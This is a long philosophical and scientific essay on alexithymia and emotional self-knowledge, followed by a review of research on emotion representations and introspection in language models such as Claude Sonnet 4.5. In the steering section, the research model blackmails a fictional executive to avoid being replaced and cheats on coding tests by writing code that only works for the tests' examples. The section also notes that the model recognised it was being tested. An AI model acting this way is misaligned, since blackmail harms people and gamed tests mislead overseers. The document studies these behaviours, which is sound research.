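If having an emotion doesn't automatically make a person aware of it, she needs some way to find out about it. In *Introspection of Emotions*, De Vlieger and Giustina argue that she can know a conscious emotion only by introspecting how it feels. They describe three stages and illustrate the first with someone stroking a chenille pullover.

1. In *primitive introspection*, she attends to the sensation in her palm without classifying it. Someone who had never felt anything soft could do this.
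2. In *reflective introspection*, she classifies the sensation as one of a kind she has had before, such as softness.
3. In a *descriptive judgement*, she finds words that would tell somebody else what it is like.

The stages correspond fairly well to the facets of alexithymia. De Vlieger and Giustina hold that introspection takes effort and has to be voluntary, so a person whose attention stays on outward events would seldom begin to introspect. Someone who has difficulty identifying feelings would fail at the second stage, and someone who has difficulty describing them would fail at the third. De Vlieger and Giustina's distinction between classifying an experience and finding words for it also resembles Lane's distinction between affective agnosia and affective anomia.

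De Vlieger and Giustina argue for requiring introspection partly through an example. Suppose a trained psychologist tells you that you are angry, and you hadn't noticed. If your anger is unconscious, they allow that it may be reasonable to take her word for it. If it is conscious, they say, you still have to attend to your experience and check that it feels like anger before you know that you are angry.

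Jane's therapist told her much the same thing, but checking is useful only to someone who can already recognise what she is looking for, and Jane found the outward signs but no sadness. De Vlieger and Giustina can explain this by saying either that her sadness was unconscious, so there was no feeling for her to find, or that it was conscious but she couldn't classify it. Jane couldn't tell which was true, so she couldn't tell whether to trust her therapist or her own inspection.

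The requirement also seems too strict as an account of knowledge in general. A woman who sees that she has snapped at three people since breakfast, and concludes that she is angry, may be right for good reasons. She can apologise and stay out of the next argument. It would be odd to deny that she knows she is angry just because she hasn't found the feeling. She does lack knowledge of what her anger is like, and De Vlieger and Giustina are more convincing when they say that introspection is necessary for that.

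### Knowing an emotion through the body and one's goals

Stichter and Fridland (2025), in *Emotional Self-Knowledge*, give the body a larger role. They hold that emotions are *embodied appraisals*, evaluations of a situation in relation to what a person wants or cares about, accompanied by physiological changes. Knowing the state of her body therefore helps a person know her emotion, which in turn helps her find out what she cares about. O'Reilly, for instance, might have learned from his anger that the first-year course mattered to him more than he had thought.

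Applied to alexithymia, this theory predicts that people who perceive their bodies poorly will also be poor at identifying their emotions. Stichter and Fridland cite studies that support the link, but the wider evidence from heartbeat counting is inconsistent. Their theory also predicts that people who don't recognise their emotions will often be wrong about their own priorities, which researchers could test without measuring interoception. For example, if Jane had been able to understand what her tears meant, she might have learned how much the lack of closeness in her marriage mattered to her.

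Stichter and Fridland use alexithymia mainly to argue that emotional self-knowledge is good for mental health. Their evidence is that more self-knowledge goes with better health and less goes with worse. They describe this as a double dissociation, which they call the gold standard for inferring causes. But these are two descriptions of one correlation. A double dissociation normally requires one patient who has lost the first of two abilities and kept the second, and another patient with the reverse pattern. The correlation could also arise because depression and anxiety make feelings harder to sort out.

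Emotional self-knowledge may be a skill that people can improve with practice. If so, a woman with alexithymia may have the concept of anger and adequate signals from her body, and lack only practice in connecting them. This fits the finding that interventions can lower alexithymia scores.

### Interpreting oneself from the outside

A person can also identify her own emotions much as she identifies other people's. In one of Coliva's examples, a mother compares how she treats her two children and infers that she prefers her daughter. In another, a man concludes that he is in love from how he behaves when a friend is near and how he feels at the prospect of her marrying. Other people believe what a friend tells them about their feelings, or predict how they will react from how they reacted last time. Coliva calls all of this *third-personal* self-knowledge and stresses that each method can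 fail; the man who thinks he is in love, for example, may only be possessive.

Jane seems to have learned much of what she knew about her own emotions, such as her nervousness on dates, as another person would, by inferring it from her circumstances. An alexithymic person can be right about herself fairly often this way, because people's emotions usually fit their circumstances.

Coliva denies, however, that people could know their minds only by inference. An inference needs premises, and if a person had to infer every mental state that served as a premise, she could never begin. She must therefore know at least one of her mental states directly. Alexithymia is compatible with this argument, because people with alexithymia can usually say directly what they believe and intend, and often what they feel in their stomachs.

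According to Coliva, direct, or *first-personal*, self-knowledge has three features. It doesn't come from observation or inference. A person who is in a mental state can normally say so, provided she has the relevant concepts and is lucid and attentive. And if she sincerely says she is in that state, she normally is. Coliva argues that these features are part of what it is to have psychological concepts and to be a rational agent. If a person persistently failed to know her own mental states, we would have reason to doubt that she had the concepts. If she clearly had them, because she applied them properly to others, we would have to doubt her rationality.

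Jane appears to be the person described in the second half of that dilemma, but she doesn't seem irrational. She worked as a manager, sought help, and looked for an explanation of her condition. But Coliva's demanding idea of rationality requires a person to know, for the most part, what she is doing and why, so that she can answer for it. Coliva imagines a woman who learns what she intends only by seeing herself push a cart around a supermarket. Such a person would be a stranger to herself and not fully responsible for her actions. A father who shouts at his children and can't tell that he is angry has this problem to a small degree, since he doesn't know why he shouted.

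But the problem is limited to emotions. The father knows that he believes the children are late for school and that he intends to drive them there. Coliva's dilemma concerns massive failures of self-knowledge, and not knowing one's emotions while knowing one's beliefs, intentions and aches is a much smaller failure.

Coliva could also deny that alexithymia is a failure of first-personal knowledge. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people are poor judges of their current feelings, and can fail to see that they are angry when it's obvious to others. Coliva replies that they know the feeling itself but fail to connect it correctly with the rest of the emotion, such as a tendency to snap at people, which would be a mistake of self-interpretation. On this view, a woman with alexithymia might notice her tight chest without seeing that it belongs to anger. This reply protects Coliva's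 theory, but it suggests that most people's knowledge that they are angry also depends on interpretation, and the theory then has to explain why they usually seem to know it immediately.

### Whether she has only part of the concept

Coliva's dilemma leads to a strong objection to the whole puzzle. Someone who never applies "angry" to herself on the basis of how she feels may not fully have the concept. She knows what causes anger, how an angry face looks and what angry people do, but not what anger feels like. If her concept is incomplete in this way, it's no surprise that she can't apply it to her own feelings.

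De Vlieger and Giustina's theory makes this objection more specific. They think classifying an experience requires a *phenomenal concept*, one tied to how that kind of experience feels. A person can have such a concept without the word for it, as when she recognises a shade of blue but has never heard the word "cobalt". Presumably she can also have the word without the phenomenal concept. Jane would then know the public meaning of "sad", which was all her recognition tests required, but lack a phenomenal concept of sadness to apply to her own feelings.

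The usual definition of an emotion concept doesn't settle whether self-application is part of the concept, because someone could know everything the definition lists from books. Defenders of the objection will say the definition leaves out the most important part, while critics will say the objection succeeds only by defining the concept to include self-application.

It is better to say that people have concepts to different degrees. For example, a waiter who has lost his sense of smell still knows that a corked wine smells of damp cardboard, that a tainted cork causes it, and that a guest will send the bottle back, but he can't tell a corked glass from a sound one by sniffing. It would be misleading to say either that he doesn't know what "corked" means or that he knows everything about it that his colleagues do. Once we have described what he can and can't do, there is no further question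 about whether he "really" has the concept.

The same goes for anger. A woman who has never recognised it in herself has less of the concept than O'Reilly, who has done so many times and missed it once. Most people who score high on the TAS-20 probably fall between the two, recognising their anger when it is intense and missing it when it is mild. The objection hardly applies to them, because they sometimes apply the concept from within. It might not fully apply even to Jane, since she recognised that she was bored or relieved.

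Acquired alexithymia is harder for the objection to explain, because the patient presumably had the felt part of the concept before her injury. If she can no longer tell when she is angry, she may have lost that part, or she may have kept it and lost the signals, the attention or the ability to retrieve it. We could find out by asking whether she remembers what anger was like and how it differed from fear. If she does, something other than a missing part of the concept keeps her from recognizing her anger.

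Saying that someone has only part of an emotion concept merely restates that she doesn't apply it to herself, unless a separate test supports the claim. One possible test measures what Simply Psychology's *When Feelings Blur* calls affective abstraction, the ability to group different experiences, such as fear of heights and fear of predators, under one emotion. In the experiment it summarises, people who found this harder tended to be more alexithymic. A person with this difficulty might understand standard examples of fear but not see that her dread of a phone call is also fear. The difficulty would be an independent sign that she has only part of the concept. But it was also associated with depression and autistic traits, so it isn't specific to alexithymia, and its correlation with alexithymia doesn't show which came first.

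### Being right by inference and being right by access

A person who has most of the concept can apply it to herself by noticing how she feels or by inferring it from her situation, and her words may not reveal which she did. Suppose a landlord unfairly keeps the deposits of two tenants, Nora and Ruth, and both are angry. Nora feels her face grow hot and wants to shout at him. Ruth notices nothing like this, but she sees that he has cheated her and knows that people get angry about that. Each says, "I'm angry with him." Both are right and could explain why.

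A month later he returns the money with a polite apology. Both women are still angry. Nora says so, slightly embarrassed. Ruth reasons that the matter has ended well and says she is pleased, basing her report on her changed situation rather than on her anger.

Nora is right by *access*, because her judgement depends on her state and would have been different if she had stopped being angry. Ruth's first answer was right by *inference* from evidence that her neighbours also had, much as someone can give an accurate heartbeat count by counting seconds.

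If Ruth notices that she is slamming cupboard doors, she can still correct herself and infer that she is angry. O'Reilly similarly realises, in Lyons's words, that he "must have become very angry", which is how people speak when they infer something from evidence. Inference from behaviour is better than inference from the situation alone, because anger affects behaviour. But it often comes only after the person has shouted or slammed a door.

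The boundary isn't always sharp. Ruth might notice a tight stomach and infer that she is angry. Coliva counts this as third-personal because it is an inference, even though only Ruth can feel the tightness. With practice, she might make the inference so quickly that she no longer noticed it. On Rosenthal's higher-order theory, the thought that she is angry could then make her anger conscious, because it would no longer seem to her to come from inference. If emotional self-knowledge is a skill, as Stichter and Fridland think, this may be roughly how people first acquire access.

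Access doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Nora could mistake shame for anger because both make her face hot. She differs from Ruth in the source of her judgement, so a test has to separate a person's state from the one anyone would expect in her situation. Asking people with alexithymia how they feel after an insult or at a funeral can't do this. Asking them when they are upset for no obvious reason would be more informative, if researchers had other evidence that they were upset.

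The noisy office comes close to such a test, and the workers did badly even though nobody had selected them for alexithymia. Jäger suggests that they had grown used to the stress, since less experienced workers in an earlier study reported more stress after a much shorter exposure. Whatever the reason, people without alexithymia may also rely on their circumstances more than they realise when they say how they feel, and so could differ from Ruth only in degree.

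This matters for judging treatment. A therapist could teach Ruth to consider what has happened to her lately and to watch for slammed doors. She would then be right about her feelings more often and would probably score lower on the TAS-20, even if she were no better at noticing her anger the way Nora does.

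## Emotion representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Ruth worked out that she was angry from what her landlord had done, without noticing any anger in herself. A language model might produce "I'm frustrated" in much the same way. It learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a vast amount of writing, mostly by people, including many accounts of cheated tenants. To compare its reports with those of people with alexithymia, we need to know whether it has anything like emotion concepts, and whether it has anything like an emotional state that its reports could describe correctly or incorrectly.

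### What test scores can show

In 2023, Elyoseph and colleagues gave the LEAS to ChatGPT. It scored well above the general population, and close to the maximum of 100 when they repeated the test a month later. But they had replaced "you" in the scenes with a human, so ChatGPT was describing how two other people would feel rather than how it would feel itself. Even with the original wording, its answers would have been only about imagined feelings.

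GPT-4, an early model, also matched or exceeded people on some tests of theory of mind, according to a study cited in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). Such scores depend only on what a model writes, so they don't show whether it has one representation of sadness that it uses for funerals, farewells and failed exams, or many separate associations between phrases.

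### How the researchers found the representations

Sofroniew and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so they could examine what happened inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. A pattern in these numbers that appears whenever the text concerns sadness may be the model's representation of sadness.

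The researchers looked for such patterns in four steps:

1. They had Claude write short stories about a character who felt one of 171 emotions. There were 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as two friends applying for the same job. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
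3. From the average for each emotion, they subtracted the average across all the emotions. What remained for "sad" was whatever distinguished the sad stories from emotional stories in general.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation that also occurred in emotionally neutral dialogues.

They call each resulting pattern an *emotion vector*. The vector also serves as a *probe*. The more closely the activations at a token match the "sad" vector, the more active the concept of sadness is at that token.

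The probes worked on text that the researchers hadn't used to make them. When a user wrote that his dog had died that morning, the "sad" probe's activation rose, although the message didn't name the emotion. Strengthening the "sad" vector's contribution to the output made words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely. The vectors' main dimension of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. The second dimension had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

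### Whether word associations would be enough

Some of these results may require little more than information about which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with *static word embeddings*, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented a story by averaging the lists for all its words, which discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same representation.

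Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model wrote under the same instructions. Using his averages, he identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for guessing. Using only the embedding of each emotion's name, he got 28% to 33% right. A story about grief is full of words that occur near "grief", even if that word never appears.

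So the ban on emotion words doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected that simple embeddings might reproduce the arrangement of the emotions. But Barenholtz used different stories, so his figures don't show how much of Claude's performance came from word associations.

Another of Anthropic's tests is much harder to explain this way. A user says he feels great and his pain has gone after taking some Tylenol (paracetamol), and asks for help getting more. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose he has taken, which is either 1,000 mg, an ordinary amount, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. In the model's early layers, the "terrified" probe showed no clear difference between the two, but in later layers it was considerably higher for the larger dose. The user had expressed no fear, so the model must have combined the number with the rest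 of the message to represent a frightening situation.

Barenholtz accepts that averaged embeddings can't test this result. The result is better evidence for an emotion concept than the stories are, because it concerns what causes fear and not just the words that usually accompany fear.

### What changed when the researchers altered the vectors

An emotion concept also includes what the emotion makes people do. To test whether the vectors affected behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues used *steering*, which means adding the vectors to the model's activations, or subtracting them, while it is running.

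In one experiment, researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means the model would choose the activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously chosen equally often.

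Two further experiments concerned serious misbehaviour. In the first, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it blackmailed him. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised too readily that it was being tested. In the second, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. The researchers counted how often it cheated, for example by writing code that worked only for the examples in the tests.

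| Behaviour | Vector | Weakened | Unchanged | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on one coding task | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

These changes were small, at 5% of the typical size of the model's activations. Across seven coding tasks, with steering over a range twice as wide, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the "desperate" representation was weakened and about 70% of the time when it was strengthened.

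Strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effects didn't depend only on whether an emotion was pleasant. A small increase in "angry" made blackmail more common, but a large increase made it less common, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. These differences suggest that the vectors capture some of what distinguishes one emotion's effects from another's.

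Steering a representation may give it effects it doesn't normally have, so Sofroniew and colleagues also ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings before the model had written anything. This fits the steering results, but six versions are few, and some other difference between them could have affected both the readings and the blackmail rate.

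On the coding task, strengthening the "desperate" representation made the model cheat, but its text stayed calm and showed no clear sign of desperation. This resembles the experiments in which people's bodies responded strongly but they reported little feeling. However, the model was explaining code and nobody had asked how it felt, so its calm text wasn't a denial of desperation.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

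A reply to an angry customer shouldn't usually be angry, so a model has to keep the user's emotion separate from the tone of its own answer. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of a user's message and again just before the reply, in conversations where the user's emotion and the reply's tone should differ. The two sets of measurements correlated at only 0.11. Those taken just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (0.87) than those taken from the user's message (0.59).

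To find out how the model distinguishes the human's emotions from the assistant's, the researchers had dialogues written between a human and an AI assistant, each assigned a randomly chosen emotion. For example, the human might be excited and the assistant melancholy. They then calculated vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turns, which gave four sets of vectors.

| | During the human's turns | During the assistant's turns |
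|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The vector for the human's anger while the human was speaking closely resembled the vector for the assistant's anger while the assistant was speaking. The two vectors for the other speaker, meaning whoever was not speaking at the time, also resembled each other. But the vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker were almost unrelated. The matching vectors were diagonal from each other in the table. If the model had one representation for the human's anger and another for the assistant's, the vectors in each row would have matched instead.

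The model represents anger in the current speaker differently from anger in the other participant, and it seems to use the same two representations whoever the speakers are. When the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got very similar vectors. They found no emotion representation specific to the assistant, although they say their methods may have missed one.

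The vectors from the original stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker vectors. On the messages that implied an emotion without naming it, the story probes and the present-speaker probes shared about 66% of their variance on average, though much less for "calm" and "loving". So the representation active when Claude writes a worried reply overlaps with the one active when it reads about a worried character.

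Sofroniew and colleagues describe the stories as third-person, but their instructions asked for a mixture of first- and third-person narration. In a first-person story, the worried character is also the speaker, which could account for some of the overlap. Calculating separate vectors from first-person stories ("I kept wiping my palms") and third-person stories ("James wiped his palms") would show whether the present-speaker representation extends to third-person characters.

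The other-speaker vectors seem to represent a reaction to the other speaker's emotion as well as the emotion itself. When a user sent a plain greeting, strengthening the vector for an afraid other speaker led the model to offer reassurance, and strengthening the one for an angry other speaker led it to apologise. The vector for an angry other speaker was also closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" and "guilty". This may partly reflect how Claude writes dialogue. It wrote the examples, and may have had characters respond to each other in the usual ways even though their emotions were assigned at random.

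### Self-application or keeping track of the speaker

The present-speaker representation could work the way an interpreter does when she translates both sides of a quarrel between two neighbours. When the first neighbour shouts, she says "I'm furious", and when the second complains, she says "I'm hurt". She has to know who is speaking and what that person feels, but she isn't applying either concept to herself. The assistant would be one more person whose lines the model has to supply.

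Using one representation for everybody doesn't rule out self-application. A woman who says "I am angry" uses the same concept of anger that she uses for her sister, and the word "I" refers to whoever says it. She adds that the angry person is herself. A model could in principle add this too, by combining "the present speaker is angry" with the information that the present speaker is the character whose words it is producing.

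One of Anthropic's checks counts against the idea that the model represents the assistant's emotions in a special way. The researchers presented the dialogues between Person 1 and Person 2 as a story told by the assistant, so that the assistant produced all the words but the characters were the ones speaking in the story. The vectors were again very similar to the original ones. The model thus seems to represent a character's emotion during the character's lines much as it represents the assistant's emotion during the assistant's reply. This fits the comparison with the interpreter better than the comparison with someone speaking for herself.

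It is also hard to call any of this self-application. O'Reilly's anger at the curriculum meeting was separate from his judgement that he was angry, which came later. In the model, the same kind of representation seems to stand for anger when the model reads about an angry stranger, and it can also make the assistant behave like an angry person. If it becomes active during a reply, it could be the nearest thing the model has to an angry state, or a representation of how an angry character would continue. In either case, the model would need a further step to judge "I am angry".

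To compare statements about oneself and about someone else more directly, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model complete "He feels" and "I feel" while they strengthened various emotion vectors. In both cases, the matching emotion word became more likely. But for "I feel", words for related emotions often became more likely too, and the sampled sentences reflected the emotion less clearly. With "desperate" strengthened, the model described the man as feeling "desperate and hopeless", but described itself as functional and unable to sleep, eat or feel physical pain.

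This contrast resembles the case of a person who recognises an emotion in others but not in herself, but there are more ordinary explanations for it. The prompt gave no information about the man, so the model was free to invent a desperate one. Anthropic also trains Claude in how to behave as an assistant, which may include cautious ways of talking about its own feelings. The contrast alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the altered representation or detected it and wrote something else.

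### Emotions that last and emotions that a speaker hides

Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign in Claude of a lasting emotional state, like the sadness that usually stays with a person for hours after bad news, even while they talk about other things. Their probes mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words. In the "calm" assistant's reply to a frantic user, for instance, the readings changed with the speaker and the phrase.

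They then tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a new kind of probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But its responses to ordinary documents were weak, and the strongest were to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

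A lasting state could still exist in a form that these probes can't detect. Language models of this kind also use *attention*, a mechanism that lets the computation at one token use the results of computations at earlier tokens. The model may therefore recover an earlier emotion when it becomes relevant, without keeping it active in between. If someone asked the model how it had felt while writing a previous answer, it could in principle use those earlier results. It could also infer a plausible emotion from the words of the answer, as any reader could.

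When the researchers looked for hidden emotions, they found a different kind of representation. They used dialogues written to show a character feeling one emotion but displaying another, such as a man who is desperate about losing a promotion but calmly wishes his colleague well. The vectors from these dialogues had little in common with those from the stories. Strengthening the hidden-sadness vector made a grieving character say "I'm fine", and the hidden-anger vector was active when people in other texts said they weren't angry.

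When users insulted Claude, its replies were calm, the ordinary "angry" probe stayed low, and the probe for hidden anger rose. Sofroniew and colleagues call the hidden-emotion vectors *emotion deflection* vectors, because they seem to represent not expressing an emotion that the situation makes likely, rather than an emotion that the model has but doesn't recognise. Their steering results support this interpretation. Strengthening the hidden-anger vector had little or no effect on blackmail, whereas a real increase in anger should have changed behaviour more. The probes also responded to some strongly positive messages, which the researchers can't explain.

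Even on the most generous reading, this would resemble someone who conceals her anger more than someone with alexithymia. A person who says "I'm fine" to end a conversation may know exactly what she feels. But Jane, as far as anyone could tell, was sincere when she said she wasn't sad.

### Whether these are emotions or only concepts of emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on its representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that it feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even the term "functional" is too strong.

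Their first argument starts from brain imaging studies, which haven't found that an emotion such as fear produces one consistent pattern of brain activity across people and occasions. If human fear varies so much, they argue, a single consistent "afraid" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear is than like fear itself.

This argument is weaker than it may seem, because the method always produces one vector per emotion. Averaging activations over 1,200 stories about fear gives a single "afraid" vector, however much the stories differ. The conclusion may still be right, and it would support the half of the comparison with alexithymia that requires the model to represent emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross accept that the model has learned to do this, but they doubt that it has emotions to which it could apply those concepts.

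Their second argument is that an emotion reorganises how a person processes everything else. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the person to run, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They say the structure of a language model's computation is fixed, and that an emotion representation influences the next word just as any other feature of the context does.

Even with a fixed structure, an emotion representation could change what the model attends to, because the weight the model gives to each earlier part of a text depends on its current activations. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism to explain the preference results, but they didn't test it. The steering experiments also don't show that the effects last without continued steering, because the researchers applied the vector throughout the blackmail experiment. Goldenberg and Gross are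 therefore right that nobody has shown the kind of reorganisation they describe. However, they wrongly attribute the 72% rate of blackmail to strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" together, when strengthening "desperate" alone was enough to produce it.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reaches a position between the two by applying four standards that philosophers have proposed for deciding whether a model really represents something:

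- *Use*: the representation affects the output. Zare finds strong evidence for this from steering, but not for the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that emotions bring.
- *Coherence*: it behaves consistently, for instance when someone rephrases a sentence. The orderly arrangement of the vectors gives this partial support.
- *Uniformity*: one way of reading the representation works across different subjects. Zare considers this unproven, since using the same vectors for different speakers is another matter.
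- *Accuracy*: the representation is reliably correct. For emotions, Zare sees no direct equivalent, only the question of whether a response is appropriate.

Accuracy has a fairly clear meaning when the model represents a character's emotion, because the researchers chose the emotion and can check the probe against their choice. They have no such record when the model represents the assistant's emotion. They can check whether the representation predicts the tone and content of the reply, but not whether the assistant was "really" desperate. Researchers face a similar problem with Jane's tears.

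### Evidence from other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's activations, so they can't directly repeat the main experiments. Similar findings from other models make it less likely that the results are specific to Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues, who had earlier found representations of several emotions in other language models and used them to steer the models' behaviour.

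Barenholtz describes a 2026 study in which Tagliabue and colleagues examined 25 openly available models from five families. In every model, they found a direction that separated sentences about pain from sentences about fear, sadness and other states. Strengthening this direction made the models produce first-person statements of worthlessness and failure, and choose actions such as deleting a user's photographs. Unlike in the "desperate" example from Claude, steering changed what the models said about themselves.

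Barenholtz found that averaged word embeddings could also separate the painful sentences from the others, though less well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the embeddings scored 0.85 to 0.88 on the main set of sentences, and the language models scored 0.91 to 1.00. Unlike the models, the embeddings also had trouble telling pain from intense pleasure. As with emotions, reading a concept from a model's activations is weak evidence of anything beyond word associations. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the concept's representation and observing the effects.

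## Tests of whether language models' self-reports track their internal states

Smith and colleagues compared what Jane said about each photograph with how much her skin responded. Researchers can similarly measure a language model's internal state with a probe, ask the model about that state, and check whether its answers rise and fall with the measurement. Unlike with Jane, they can also set the state themselves by adding a vector to the model's activations. If the model's answer changes while the text it is given stays the same, the answer must depend on the state.

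Keeping the text the same matters because a model can read its own earlier words. If a vector for sadness makes it write a gloomy recipe, it can infer sadness from the recipe, much as Ruth could infer her anger from slamming cupboard doors.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four requirements for a model's description of its own state to count as introspection:

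- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
- *Grounding*: it would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a language model only because its makers trained it to say so is accurate, but its answer isn't grounded.
- *Internality*: the state affects the description directly, and not through words the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before it says so.

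The last requirement is needed because a state can cause a correct report without the model representing that it is in that state. Suppose researchers stimulate whatever makes a model say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" because such answers usually begin that way, and continue with "love" because the stimulation has made that word likely. The answer would be correct and caused by the state, but nothing in the model would have represented the fact that it was thinking about love. Lindsey notes that the requirement resembles Rosenthal's higher-order thought. He has only indirect evidence that any model meets it.

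### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey works at Anthropic and ran his experiments on Claude models in 2025. To make a vector for "dust", he recorded a model's activations when he asked it to talk about dust, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might insert a thought into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it detected an inserted thought and what it was about.

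An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning that concept. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. When Lindsey inserted nothing, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

He also tested two less interesting explanations. The vectors might have made the model answer yes to any question, but they didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Or the model might have claimed to detect a thought because that let it talk about dust. But it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing.

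The failures are as relevant to alexithymia as the successes. After Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean", the model once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept clearly affected the answer, yet the model denied detecting it, much as Jane denied sadness with tears in her eyes. In another case, the model denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then reversed its answer. By then it had evidence from its own behaviour, as O'Reilly did when his colleagues remarked on his temper.

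Success also depended on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but 2 of the 50 answers hinted at the right concept. Some answers in the main experiment described emotional reactions to the inserted thought. Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up, since he could check only whether it detected the thought and named it correctly.

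### Detecting a change without identifying it

In later experiments, Lederman and Mahowald (2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*) found that large, openly available models could often detect that something had happened without being able to identify the inserted concept. This is a little like a person with alexithymia who says that she feels something but doesn't know what. The models' guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and wrong guesses came earlier in the answer than correct ones.

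Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the model responsible. The study uses models that other researchers can inspect, but it isn't an independent replication because Lindsey is a co-author. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found components that favour answering no by default. Other components respond to an inserted vector and weaken the first ones, making a yes more likely. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

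According to Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Hahami and colleagues found that a general shift towards answering yes could explain the apparent detection in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Macar and colleagues argue against this explanation for Gemma. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and added the difference between the two concepts' vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite direction. For 23% of the pairs, the model reported a thought both times. If a vector worked only by pushing the model towards yes, its opposite should have pushed the model towards no.

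Ferrara had also tested eight open models from seven families and found that they reported changes to their activations no better than chance, although a probe could read the changes. The results may differ partly because the studies used different models. Gemma 3 27B did best among open models of similar size. One of the models that Macar and colleagues tested has 235 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, while Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion.

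### Rating happiness from 0 to 9

Asking a model about an inserted vector is odd because nothing like it happens in ordinary use. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) instead measured states that arose during conversations. They studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. Topics included everyday tasks and situations likely to provoke particular states.

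The study made probes for four pairs of opposites: sad and happy (which it calls wellbeing), bored and interested, distracted and focused, and impulsive and planning. For each pair, a model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, under opposite instructions, such as to be sad and to be happy. The difference between the model's activations in the two cases gave the probe.

After every turn, they asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9", with similar questions for the other states. They then removed the question and answer so that these couldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They calculated each rating by averaging the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, if it gave 7 a probability of 70% and 8 a probability of 30%, the rating was 7.3. This reveals small changes even in a model that would write "7" every time.

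By the tenth turn of a conversation, models on average rated themselves as happier, more interested and more focused, while the probe readings for all three states fell. After adjusting for these trends, Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with probe readings from different moments. An association of 0.33 means that when the probe reading is one standard deviation higher, the rating is a third of a standard deviation higher on average.

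| When they read the probe | Association with the rating (range over the four states) |
|---|---|
| During the model's last reply, before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| As it began to answer the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| As it began its next reply in the original conversation, without the question | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The rating was therefore a poor guide to the model's state before the question, which is the state a researcher would want to know about. But in Hickman and colleagues' study, people's reports of arousal matched their skin conductance about as poorly, so a weak match alone doesn't show that a model is unusually bad at self-report.

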